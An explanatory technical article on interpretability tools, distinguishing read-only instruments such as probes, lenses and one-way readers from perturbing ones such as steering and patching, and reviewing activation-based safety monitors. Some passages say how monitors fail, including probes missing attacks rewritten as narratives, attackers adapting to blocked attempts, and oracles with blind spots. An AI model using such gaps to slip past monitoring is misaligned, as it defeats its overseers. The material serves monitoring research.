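# When measuring a neural network changes it: read-only and perturbing instruments in interpretability

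## What counts as disturbing a network

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers use tools to study a network's internal computation, and developers now run some of these tools as monitors to catch misuse or deception while a model is running. Some tools copy numbers out of the network without changing it. Others overwrite numbers inside it, add text to its input or retrain it, which changes the computation being studied. A finding about the changed computation is evidence about the original only if someone has checked how much the two differ.

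An *instrument* is any tool used to measure a network, from a small classifier that takes one layer's activations as input to a request that the model explain itself. The *native run* is the computation the network would have done on the same input without the instrument. Measurement in physics is a poor guide here, because every disturbance in a neural network comes from an identifiable operation in the code.

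### How a transformer turns text into a probability

Almost all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the machinery as a series of additions. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. That vector starts the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice:

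- after attention: x′ = x + Attention(x at this position and all earlier ones)
- after the feed-forward block: x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at each position up to and including the current one. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors from those positions. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. An *activation* is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position, and one run through all the layers is a *forward pass*.

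Since layers only add to the stream, a change at layer 10 carries into later layers unless something cancels it. The change can also spread to later tokens, but not earlier ones, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. It reaches later tokens through the *KV cache*, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. An altered activation produces altered keys and values in the layers above it, and these stay in the cache after the instrument is removed.

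After the final layer, the model multiplies the last residual vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to one. The software then samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A random seed determines the draws.

Researchers usually measure a disturbance with cross-entropy loss, KL divergence, or both. *Cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. *KL divergence* compares two output distributions P and Q by summing P × ln(P/Q) over tokens. It is measured in nats and is zero only if the distributions are identical.

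### A network with two numbers

Suppose a model has an activation of (2, 1) and a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". Applying output weights of (1, −1) gives the gap between the "yes" logit and the "no" logit, which is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The softmax probability of "yes" is then 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), or about 0.731.

An instrument that copies (2, 1) into a file leaves the gap at 1 and the probability of "yes" at 0.731. Suppose instead that the instrument replaces the original with (1.8, 1.1), the sort of small error a sparse autoencoder makes when it rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The gap falls to 0.7 and the probability of "yes" to about 0.668. The KL divergence is 0.731 × ln(0.731/0.668) + 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.332), or about 0.009 nats.

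That is negligible for many purposes, but the loss on a single token changes by more. If the next token is "yes", the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.403. If it is "no", the loss falls from 1.313 to 1.103. The average of these two changes, weighted by the native probabilities, is the same 0.009. An instrument can therefore disturb a network and improve its loss on a particular text, which is one reason to be wary of using loss as the only test.

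Sampling also hides the disturbance. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and emits "yes" if the draw falls below the probability of "yes". A draw of 0.50 gives "yes" in both runs, but a draw of 0.70 gives "yes" in the native run and "no" in the altered one, and the two runs then continue from different texts. The runs disagree on only about one draw in sixteen, so someone comparing a handful of outputs would probably see no difference, while a comparison of activations would show the disturbance immediately.

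### The comparison that defines read-only

An instrument is *read-only* if every activation and output of the network is the same with it as without it, in two runs that use the same weights, input and random seed. It is *perturbing* if it changes activations, context or weights that the reported computation depends on.

Tong and Yu (2026), in *Bypass Observation*, build the same condition into an architecture. An observation head decodes the activation at some layer into words, and no later layer takes the head's output as input, so the final answer cannot depend on the head. Tong and Yu ran no experiments, but the wiring is enough to establish this property. They do assume "deterministic execution and identical numerical kernels". That assumption matters because Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing only the number of prompts a server processes together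 shifted activations in a common 16-bit format.

The logit lens is a familiar read-only instrument. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines it as applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional prediction from that point in the network. The lens is read-only because the model's forward pass continues from the original, unaltered activation.

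A read-only instrument can still add computation. Tong and Yu estimate that a full-vocabulary readout at every layer adds about 34% to a layer's arithmetic in GPT-3 and about 241% in Llama-3 8B, whose vocabulary is much larger relative to its width. The network's output is the same but may take longer to produce. The instrument is also read-only only for the run it measures. If developers use the readings as a reward during training, the weights change, and the next native run differs.

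### Activations, context, weights

A measurement tool can act on a network only through its weights, its input or its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division for methods that change a model's behaviour on purpose. Fine-tuning modifies the weights, prompting modifies the input, and steering modifies the activations by adding a chosen vector during the forward pass.

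The line between copying an activation and replacing it can be very thin in code. Researchers often attach instruments through a *hook*, a function that the software calls each time a layer has finished. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a hook in this widely used library may return nothing, in which case the layer's output passes on as it was, or return a value, which then replaces the output. The same few lines can be a recording device or an intervention depending on the return statement. (A careless hook can also return nothing and still do damage, by overwriting the vector in place before anyone has copied it.)

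Asking a model to think aloud disturbs it through its context, because each token of its reasoning enters the KV cache, which the model uses to compute later tokens. This is easier to overlook because the request seems like a way of only observing the model. Tong and Yu compare written reasoning to the reasoner's own draft, and a read-only readout to subtitles that an observer adds to a film, which can be edited without changing the film. A request for reasoning can change the answer if it comes before the answer, but not if it comes after. An explanation requested afterwards is computed anew, and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

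Retraining changes the weights, so it can affect every later run on every input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that the effect of a weight change can be rewritten as a change to the activation at the same spot, and that activation steering corresponds to the special case in which only a layer's bias term changes. Within a single forward pass, then, changes to weights and activations are partly interchangeable. Interventions also differ in reach and duration. A steering vector stops acting when someone switches it off, though what it has already left in the cache and the text remains. Added text acts for as long as it stays in the context. Fine-tuning, as Ostermann and colleagues note, is hard to reverse.

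### Disturbing a network on purpose

Much interpretability research deliberately disturbs the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound classifier on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved its internal activations. They then ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the first feed-forward block's output with the one saved from the vacuum cleaner recording. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the classifier changed its answer. In this technique, called *activation patching*, the disturbance is part of the method because researchers measure the network's response to it.

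A deliberate intervention needs a control. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, uses hooks to zero, scale, add noise to or replace chosen activations while the weights stay frozen. It compares each intervention with an unmodified baseline, a paired sham (the counterpart of a placebo) and a perturbation of matched impact, to separate the effect of disturbing a particular component from the effect of disturbance in general.

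The size of the change made to the activations also affects the result. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) expresses such a measurement as the change in output divided by the size of that change. If the change is large, the network's nonlinearity affects the measurement, while dividing by a very small change magnifies any error already in the output. Erramilli writes that changing the design "changes both what we measure and what we do to the model".

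*Attribution patching*, which Cirillo and colleagues also describe, can estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. It runs the network on both inputs, computes the gradient of the output with respect to an activation, and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs' activations. In the two-number network, the gradient of the probability with respect to the gap is 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.197. Multiplying this by the change in the gap, −0.3, gives an estimated fall of 0.059, compared with a true fall of 0.063. The method is read-only, but its error would usually be greater with a larger replacement.

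Accidental disturbance occurs when someone means to observe a run but the instrument alters it, as with the (1.8, 1.1) above, and they present the result as a reading of the original. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, ask that interfaces keep requests to observe distinguishable from requests to intervene, and that a report about a modified model never appear as a passive reading of the unmodified one. This seems the right standard, because the same operation can be legitimate or misleading depending on which run its user claims to describe.

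### An undisturbed run can still give a wrong reading

Whether an instrument disturbs the run is a separate question from whether its reading is correct. In the earlier example, an instrument could copy the activation (2, 1) exactly and correctly compute the sum of its numbers, 3. But the output depends only on the difference between the numbers, so an activation of (5, 4), with a sum of 9, gives exactly the same probabilities. If the sum happened to track the language of the text, for example, a *probe* (a small classifier trained on activations) could detect the language perfectly from a quantity that has no influence on this output.

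Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued much of the information present in activations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but left open what one can conclude from its presence. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) criticizes claims about models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text on the same grounds, since these claims often rely on evidence that one can decode a pattern, rather than evidence that the model uses it.

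The reader itself may also cause errors, though these don't change the subject model's computation. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes subject models fine-tuned to keep a word secret. An ordinary oracle could recover the word from their activations. Oracles trained further on those same subjects could develop a blind spot for that word, although one would expect the extra training to make them better at reading these subjects. Tong and Yu worry about the opposite failure, in which a fluent but incomplete or misleading readout persuades an auditor.

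Conversely, a disturbed run can give a correct result. Setting the second number of (2, 1) to zero disturbs the run and raises the gap from 1 to 2, which correctly shows that the second number had been reducing the gap by 1.

### How exact is the observation?

Interpretability researchers sometimes say their field has an advantage that no other empirical science has. Chris Olah observed in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that researchers can get the response of every neuron to as many stimuli as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), writing that "our observations are exactly precise and our experiments perfectly reproducible" and that researchers can intervene anywhere in the network with arbitrary precision.

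Instruments that copy activations can observe a network almost without disturbing it, given fixed arithmetic and access to the weights. Probes are the clearest example. They began as a way to test what can be decoded from a frozen model, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces their move into safety monitoring. The need for access is a real restriction. Conklin and North point out that OpenAI's hosted interface hides even the text of a model's reasoning, so an outside user cannot observe the model exactly.

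The claim needs rewording for perturbing instruments. A researcher can record and repeat a patched run, a steered run or a fine-tuned model's run as exactly as a native run, but the record is of the altered run. How much it reveals about the native run is an empirical question that the precision of the recording does not help to answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves grant that complete low-level knowledge has not brought understanding of the whole system.

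### The main tools

| Tool | What it does | Where it touches the native run | Read-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Classifies a copied activation | Nowhere | Yes |
| Logit lens | Decodes a copied activation into token predictions | Nowhere | Yes |
| Attention pattern | Records how strongly a head weights each earlier token | Nowhere | Yes |
| Attribution patching | Estimates an intervention's effect from gradients | Nowhere | Yes |
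| Activation oracle | A second model answers questions about copied activations | Nowhere | Yes |
| One-way reader | Extra tokens or adapters read the run's states | Nowhere, as long as the run cannot read them | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder on a copy | Breaks a copied activation into learned directions | Nowhere | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder in the forward pass | Puts its reconstruction in place of the activation | Activations | No |
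| Replacement model | Puts interpretable approximations in place of parts of the network | Activations | No, unless added error terms restore the originals |
| Ablation | Sets an activation to zero or to an average | Activations | No, on purpose |
| Activation patching | Swaps in an activation from another input | Activations | No, on purpose |
| Steering vector | Adds a chosen vector to activations | Activations | No, on purpose |
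| Request for reasoning before the answer | Adds a request and the model's reasoning to the text | Context | No |
| Question after the answer | Adds text that only later tokens can read | Context after the answer | Yes for the answer, no for what follows |
| Fine-tuning a model to report on itself | Retrains the network, then asks it | Weights | No |

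## Tools that copy activations and leave the run alone

Probes, lenses, encoders and explainers all work on copies of a model's activations. Their results go to a log or a person instead of a later layer, so even a badly trained instrument leaves the model's answer unchanged.

### Probes

A linear probe multiplies the copied activation h by a learned weight vector w, adds a bias b and turns the sum into a probability:

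p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

To train one, researchers run a frozen model on labelled examples, save the activations from one layer, and fit w and b to the labels. (Some methods train parts of the network along with the probe, which makes them a kind of fine-tuning.)

A monitor has to turn the activations of many tokens into one verdict. Averaging the token scores is the simplest way and works badly on long inputs. If an attack of 100 tokens scores +5 on each token, and the 99,900 harmless tokens around it score −1 each, the average is −0.994 and the attack disappears. An *attention probe* uses a weighted average instead:

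score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

The vectors q and v belong to the probe, so despite its name, the probe doesn't touch the model's own attention heads or add anything to the KV cache.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested such designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. On long prompts, an averaged linear probe missed 99% of attacks and an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88%. A version that computes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest missed 3%. Its weighted error across all the test sets was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to do the same job and cost more than 10,000 times as much. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. However, the ten-token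 version missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a narrative. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

A probe normally works only on the model that supplied its training activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) get around this by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred shared example texts. A probe trained on one model's angles can then run unchanged on another's. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original margin over guessing, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

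### Lenses

The logit lens lists the tokens with the highest values in W · norm(h), where h is the copied activation and W is the model's unembedding matrix. It needs no training. The tuned lens is a variant that first applies a learned correction for each layer. Patchscopes, another variant, insert the copied activation into a run on a separate prompt designed to elicit information about it. This perturbs the second run without changing the original.

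Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used the lens to recover reasoning that never appeared in text. They asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and put a string of dots between the question and the answer. On systems of equations, the dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Adding dots changes the context, so the run under study is the one that includes them, and the lens does not alter that run.

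In the addition task, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the late layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still decodable but the sum was missing. To recover such values without knowing them in advance, Brauer and colleagues subtracted the average reading across examples and gave the top 50 tokens to a language model judge, which identified the hidden values in 82–94% of cases. To check whether the judge was solving the problems itself, they repeated the test with the true values deleted from the list, and found that its success depended on those values being there.

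### The encoder half of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how strongly each learned feature is active, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those features. Reconstruction error can disturb a network only if someone puts the rebuilt activation back into it. An instrument that runs only the encoder never rebuilds the activation, so a poor autoencoder gives poor readings but does not change the run.

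*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduces each feature to a bit that is 1 if the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. It records whether a feature fired on the last token, on any token, or at least twice, and combines a few such bits with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. Its classifier for routing office tickets to IT or HR is an OR of two features, one from layer 9 and one from layer 41. This classifier beat a probe that used all 16,384 features of a layer-20 autoencoder by 10.67 percentage points.

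Over 24 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, the rules averaged 80.49% accuracy with 3.8 features each, against 81.66% for the 16,384-feature probes and 83.84% for the best probes on raw activations. This comparison favors the rules, which could draw on all 42 layers and every token, while the probes had only the last token at layer 20. With the same access, the rules trailed the 16,384-feature probes by 7.64 points. However, the rules slow the system very little. vLLM, a common engine for serving language models, kept 97–98% of its normal throughput while running 1,000 of them at once. All the accuracy figures come from fixed text-classification tasks such as spam detection, and it is unknown how well the rules would monitor a live agent.

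### Explainers that write text

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models: a verbaliser, which writes a description of a copied activation, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbaliser starts as a complete copy of the model under study, and the activation enters it where a word's embedding would normally go. Training minimises 1 − cos(R(z), h), where h is the original activation, z the description and R the reconstructor, so that the rebuilt vector points in the same direction as the original. An activation oracle similarly adds the copied vector to its own residual stream. Both tools therefore insert activations into a separate language model, whose output never reaches the model under study.

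A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction would be as good as before, but every human reader would be misled.

Denamganaï also tested how useful the descriptions are to a monitor. A language model had to pick a true account of a conversation from a set where the other accounts were just as fluent but had one or two details wrong. Using the descriptions as evidence, it got 12% of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% when it used the transcript.

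Some of this was inevitable because the explainer receives only one activation, from one layer and one token, and cannot use anything stored elsewhere. The activation is also computed from the transcript, so it can hold no more information than the transcript about a question that the transcript settles. But it may hold that information in a more usable form. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was better at inferring facts such as an essay writer's native language from the descriptions than from the text itself, under almost all of 32 phrasings.

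This result also bears on a standard objection to explainers, *text inversion*, which is that the explainer might guess the nearby text from the activation and just comment on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this by running the same chat through three fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The explainer gave a different answer for each version. Since the text was identical, the differences must have come from the activations.

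Explainers could add most to a transcript by describing the model's own processing, but they did poorly at this. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and reran the model without them to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, so an explanation that leaves something out is weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

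### Monitoring while the model writes

*AERIC* (2026) calls a monitor *same-pass* if its decision depends only on quantities that ordinary generation has already produced, with no additional forward pass. Monitors that feed extra tokens through the model are not same-pass, though they can still be read-only. A same-pass method isn't necessarily read-only, since adding a steering vector changes the activations without an extra pass. AERIC's own monitor is both, because it computes on hidden states from a frozen model and outputs only an alarm.

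The monitor combines three linear scores for each token. One predicts whether harmful text is about to begin (f), one measures evidence that the reply is safe or supportive (c), and one measures how far the state has drifted from the prompt in an unsafe direction (r). It then smooths the result over time:

g = f − αc + βr, and m(now) = 0.3g + 0.7m(previous)

The monitor raises an alarm when m passes a threshold. The three scores use 387 trained parameters in total. On Qwen3-8B, the monitor added 2.34% to response time, compared with 79.40% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model that checks text as it appears. On two sets of subtly harmful dialogue and advice, the monitor's AUROC was 0.714 and 0.858, compared with 0.683 and 0.822 for the guard model.

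The gap looks far larger on openly harmful requests, where AERIC's monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of prompts and the guard did so on 11%. But the researchers tuned the monitor's threshold to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration examples and left the guard's threshold at its default. I would put more weight on the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) present the Iris Cyber Probe, a much larger system they built for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It copies the activation entering one layer at every token and carries a small memory from token to token. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, while the language model Kimi K3,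 given the text, caught 72.7%. Part of that gap arises because the probe flags passages more readily. It also flagged 10.8% of benign passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3.

In the speed tests, users received each token only after the probe's score for it had arrived. This delayed the text, but a reading by itself did not change it. With 64 users and the probe sharing the model's processors, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a dedicated processor cut the throughput loss to 0.6%.

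### When the copy is not a copy

Assigning a PyTorch tensor to a second variable doesn't copy its data, because both variables refer to the same memory. If a hook saves an activation this way and then rescales it in place for a probe, it also rescales the model's activation. If the serving engine instead reuses that memory later, the run is unaffected but the saved activation is wrong. A hook can also change the run by storing a rounded copy of the activation and then returning that copy, which replaces the original in the forward pass.

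*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for running probes inside vLLM, where these mistakes are easy to make. For Llama-type models, vLLM postpones the last addition in each layer, so the layer passes on its feed-forward output m and the residual stream r separately, and the next layer adds them. A hook that takes only the first of the two gets m instead of m + r. If a hook correctly computes m + r but overwrites m with the sum, the next layer adds r a second time. With r = (2, 1) and m = (0.3, −0.2), the network would continue from (4.3, 1.8) instead of (2.3, 0.8).

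Khatri's library writes the sum to new memory, which also protects it when vLLM overwrites the originals. Before release, a test runs the same small models in vLLM and in Hugging Face's Transformers library and requires the activations captured at the first and last layers to agree to within one part in a thousand. The test mainly checks that the tool copies the right vector, but it would also catch many disturbances to the run, because damage at the first layer would usually change the activations at the last.

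The usual precaution is to clone the activations. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for example, describes hooks that clone and detach every captured tensor. Detaching alone is not enough, because a detached tensor is removed from gradient tracking but still shares memory with the original. A tool's name also doesn't show whether it is read-only. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that can both record and steer activations through the same mechanism.

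Even copying activations correctly may change the model's output slightly. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) compared hooked and unhooked runs of Qwen3-0.6B and found bitwise-identical output for most hook positions, but not all. One plausible reason for the differences is that extracting an intermediate value can stop the compiler from merging two operations, which changes the rounding.

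### Acting on a reading

Khatri trained a probe to detect toxic prompts from GPT-2's activations and used it to stop generation. An insulting prompt scored 0.991, and generation ended after one token, a line break, of the twenty allowed. The probe scored activations that GPT-2 would have computed anyway, so the reading was undisturbed, but the output was not what GPT-2 would have written without the probe. Once a tool can use its readings to stop, reroute or resample the output, the tool and the model form a *closed loop*, and only the part of the run before the first action is what the model would have done on its own.

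Resampling based on a probe's readings can greatly change which answers users see without altering any activations. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and a probe flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The system discards flagged answers and tries again until one passes. On each try, the chance of getting a harmful answer that passes is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and the chance of getting a harmless one that passes is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Users would then see harmful answers about 1.2% of the time (0.01 / 0.865). Anyone studying those outputs would be studying the model and the filter together. In a conversation, the answer that passes also becomes context for the next turn.

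Khatri's library distinguishes inline probes from asynchronous ones. An *inline* probe can halt a request, and generation waits for its result. An *asynchronous* probe works from a queue, and if it falls behind, it drops readings by default instead of slowing the model. Because vLLM processes many requests together, a slow inline probe can delay all of them.

Stopping a run also removes evidence about whether the alarm was correct, because nobody sees what the model would have written. Developers can avoid this by replaying recorded sessions. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam, and the estimated rate of successful, unflagged attacks fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. Attackers who can see which attempts get blocked can adapt, so the real rate would probably be higher.

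### Information the network never uses

A probe may decode information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues point out. It may also have learned the task itself. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) cites the standard check for this second problem, a *control task*, which trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If that probe also does well, the original probe's accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

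Another read-only check, the encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* (2026), reverses the usual probe by predicting the activation from known properties of the input. It then measures how much each property contributes. In the top layers of one speech model, phonetic information could be decoded with fair accuracy but accounted for a negligible share of the activation. Even a small share could affect the output, so this check measures how prominent a property is in the activation but not whether the model uses it.

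Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens covering the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

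In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Some of the features with the most weight in the probe also strongly influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False", but most did not. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's choice flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The 27% came from removing one of the larger sets. Averaged over five resamples of the data, the figures were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, so the features that matter only to the probe still have a small effect on the answers.

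Brauer and colleagues ran a similar check on their dots. They transplanted the cached keys and values at the dots from one question into the run for another. Combining the first question's fact with the second question's arithmetic gives an answer that normally ranked about 96th among the model's candidates. After the transplant, it ranked about 11th, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. The model therefore used the values read with the lens at the dots, which the lens alone could not have shown.

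## Readers inside the model with one-way information flow

A probe works only with the activations copied out for it. Some questions about a run require comparing distant parts of a conversation, and the model already has layers that do this well. Several research groups therefore run the monitor inside the model as a *one-way reader*. They add tokens that attend to the run's stored keys and values, often with small trained changes to the weights that process those tokens, and they arrange the computation so that no information flows from the added tokens back into the run.

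A classifier doesn't always need the model's own layers to detect information in a long document. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026, *Speculative Probing*) hid personal data in documents of about 2,000 tokens and trained three classifiers on Qwen3.5-9B to detect it. A classifier with 8.4 million parameters that received one vector for the whole document got 72% right, where guessing gets about 50%. A reader made of a single extra token got 100% with 8,200 parameters. So did a probe that scored every token separately and kept the highest scores, using none of the model's layers. The experiment is mainly evidence against compressing a long document into one vector.

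Flexibility is a better reason to put the reader inside the model. The reader can draw on every layer and every earlier token without anyone choosing which ones in advance, and an auditor can ask it a question in words.

### Why nothing flows back

Suppose a run has some native positions and a developer adds reader positions. The reader cannot affect the run if:

- native positions use the original weights and keep their original position numbers
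- no native position attends to a reader position
- every operation other than attention acts on each position separately

The proof is by induction on layers. Each native token gets the same embedding as it would without the reader. Suppose the native activations entering some layer match those of the native run. Their queries, keys and values then match, because the layer computes each of them from one position's activation. Each native position computes its attention weights over native positions only, so its attention output matches. Normalisation, the feed-forward block and the additions to the residual stream work on one position at a time, so the native activations leaving the layer also match. Repeating this step through the last layer shows that the logits at native positions match.

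For three native tokens and one reader token in a causal model, the attention mask looks like this:

| | Native 1 | Native 2 | Native 3 | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Native 1 attends to** | yes | no | no | no |
| **Native 2 attends to** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Native 3 attends to** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Reader attends to** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The argument requires a "no" in the last column of every native row. The mask also has to act before the softmax. Software usually adds minus infinity to a forbidden score, which removes that position from both the numerator and the denominator. Setting the reader's value vector to zero is not enough, because a visible reader still takes a share of the attention weight. If native token 3 gives equal scores to three tokens with values 3, 6 and 9, its attention output is their average, 6. Adding a visible reader with the same score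 and a value of zero lowers each weight from 1/3 to 1/4 and the output from 6 to 4.5.

In a causal model, where no token attends to later ones, a reader that comes after the native tokens needs no special mask. The developer only has to discard the reader's keys and values before the model continues. A monitor can also read in the middle of a reply. For example, the software can pause after token 500, run a ten-token reader as tokens 501 to 510, delete those ten cache entries, and then let the model generate its own token 501.

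In a bidirectional model, every token attends to every other. A reader at the end of the sequence would change the native activations from the first attention layer onwards, so the designer has to explicitly write the "no" entries in the last column.

### Masks for bidirectional models

The idea comes from work on adapting image models. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can learn a new task from a few trained vectors, called soft prompts, added to its input. The weights stay frozen, but the original tokens attend to the prompts, so the tokens' activations change. Lee, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Read-only Prompt Optimization for Vision-Language Few-shot Learning*, call this "internal representation shift". They had noticed that a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features gave more consistent results across small training sets than soft prompts did, despite having many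 more parameters.

The read-only prompts attend to the original tokens, but a mask sets every attention score toward a prompt to minus infinity. A prompt therefore cannot attend to other prompts or to itself, and its own state reaches the next layer only through the residual connection. CLIP's image encoder needs this mask because it is bidirectional, while its text encoder is causal.

Lee and colleagues trained on 16 images per class and tested on classes left out of training. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy on the new classes was 75.0% with read-only prompts, 63.2% and 71.7% with two kinds of ordinary prompt, and 74.2% for CLIP with no training. The linear classifier also leaves the representation unchanged but got only 69.2%, so leaving the activations alone can't fully explain the better result. The read-only prompts also served a different purpose from monitoring, since the adapted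 system takes its answer from them.

Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, use a more elaborate mask in diffusion language models, which fill in a block of blank positions over several passes. Such a model normally commits a token once its probability passes a high threshold, such as 0.9. LEAP tries to commit tokens earlier by checking whether the model's current first choice would survive likely future text. It appends candidate tokens for the blanks, taken from the previous pass, along with a second copy of each blank, and runs everything together. Three rules govern attention:

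| Position | Attends to |
|---|---|
| Original token | Original tokens only |
| Candidate token | Original tokens and itself |
| Copied blank | Original tokens, itself, and candidates for other positions |

The first rule gives what the paper calls path isolation, as the layer-by-layer argument above proves. The second rule keeps candidates from attending to one another. Otherwise, a candidate for position 5 might pick up information about the candidate for position 7, and the copy of blank 7 would then receive information about its own proposed answer through position 5. Every appended token reuses the position number of its blank, and none enters the cache.

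On two test sets, the appended tokens lengthened the sequence by 1.2–3.6% and each pass by 4.2–9.0%. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, LEAP cut the number of passes from 176 to 125 by using its readings to commit tokens early. Those tokens become context for the next pass, so the readings affect later passes even though they don't disturb the pass in which they are taken.

### Adapters that switch on after a marker

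A soft prompt changes only the reader's input, while an adapter also changes the weights the reader uses. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner trained matrices, B and A.

Ordinary LoRA applies to every token. If a developer switches it on to review a finished conversation, the software must recompute the whole conversation with the altered weights, and the reader sees a new version of the run. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a chosen marker onwards. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, write the computation as:

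h′ₙₜ = (Wₙ + mₜ (α/R) BₙAₙ) hₙₜ

Here hₙₜ is the vector entering module n at token t, R is the rank of the adapter (the width of the thin matrices), and α is a scaling constant. The switch mₜ is 0 before the marker and 1 from the marker on. Before the marker, the formula reduces to the native computation Wₙhₙₜ, and causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions. Greenewald and colleagues prove that all internal states before the marker are identical with and without the adapter.

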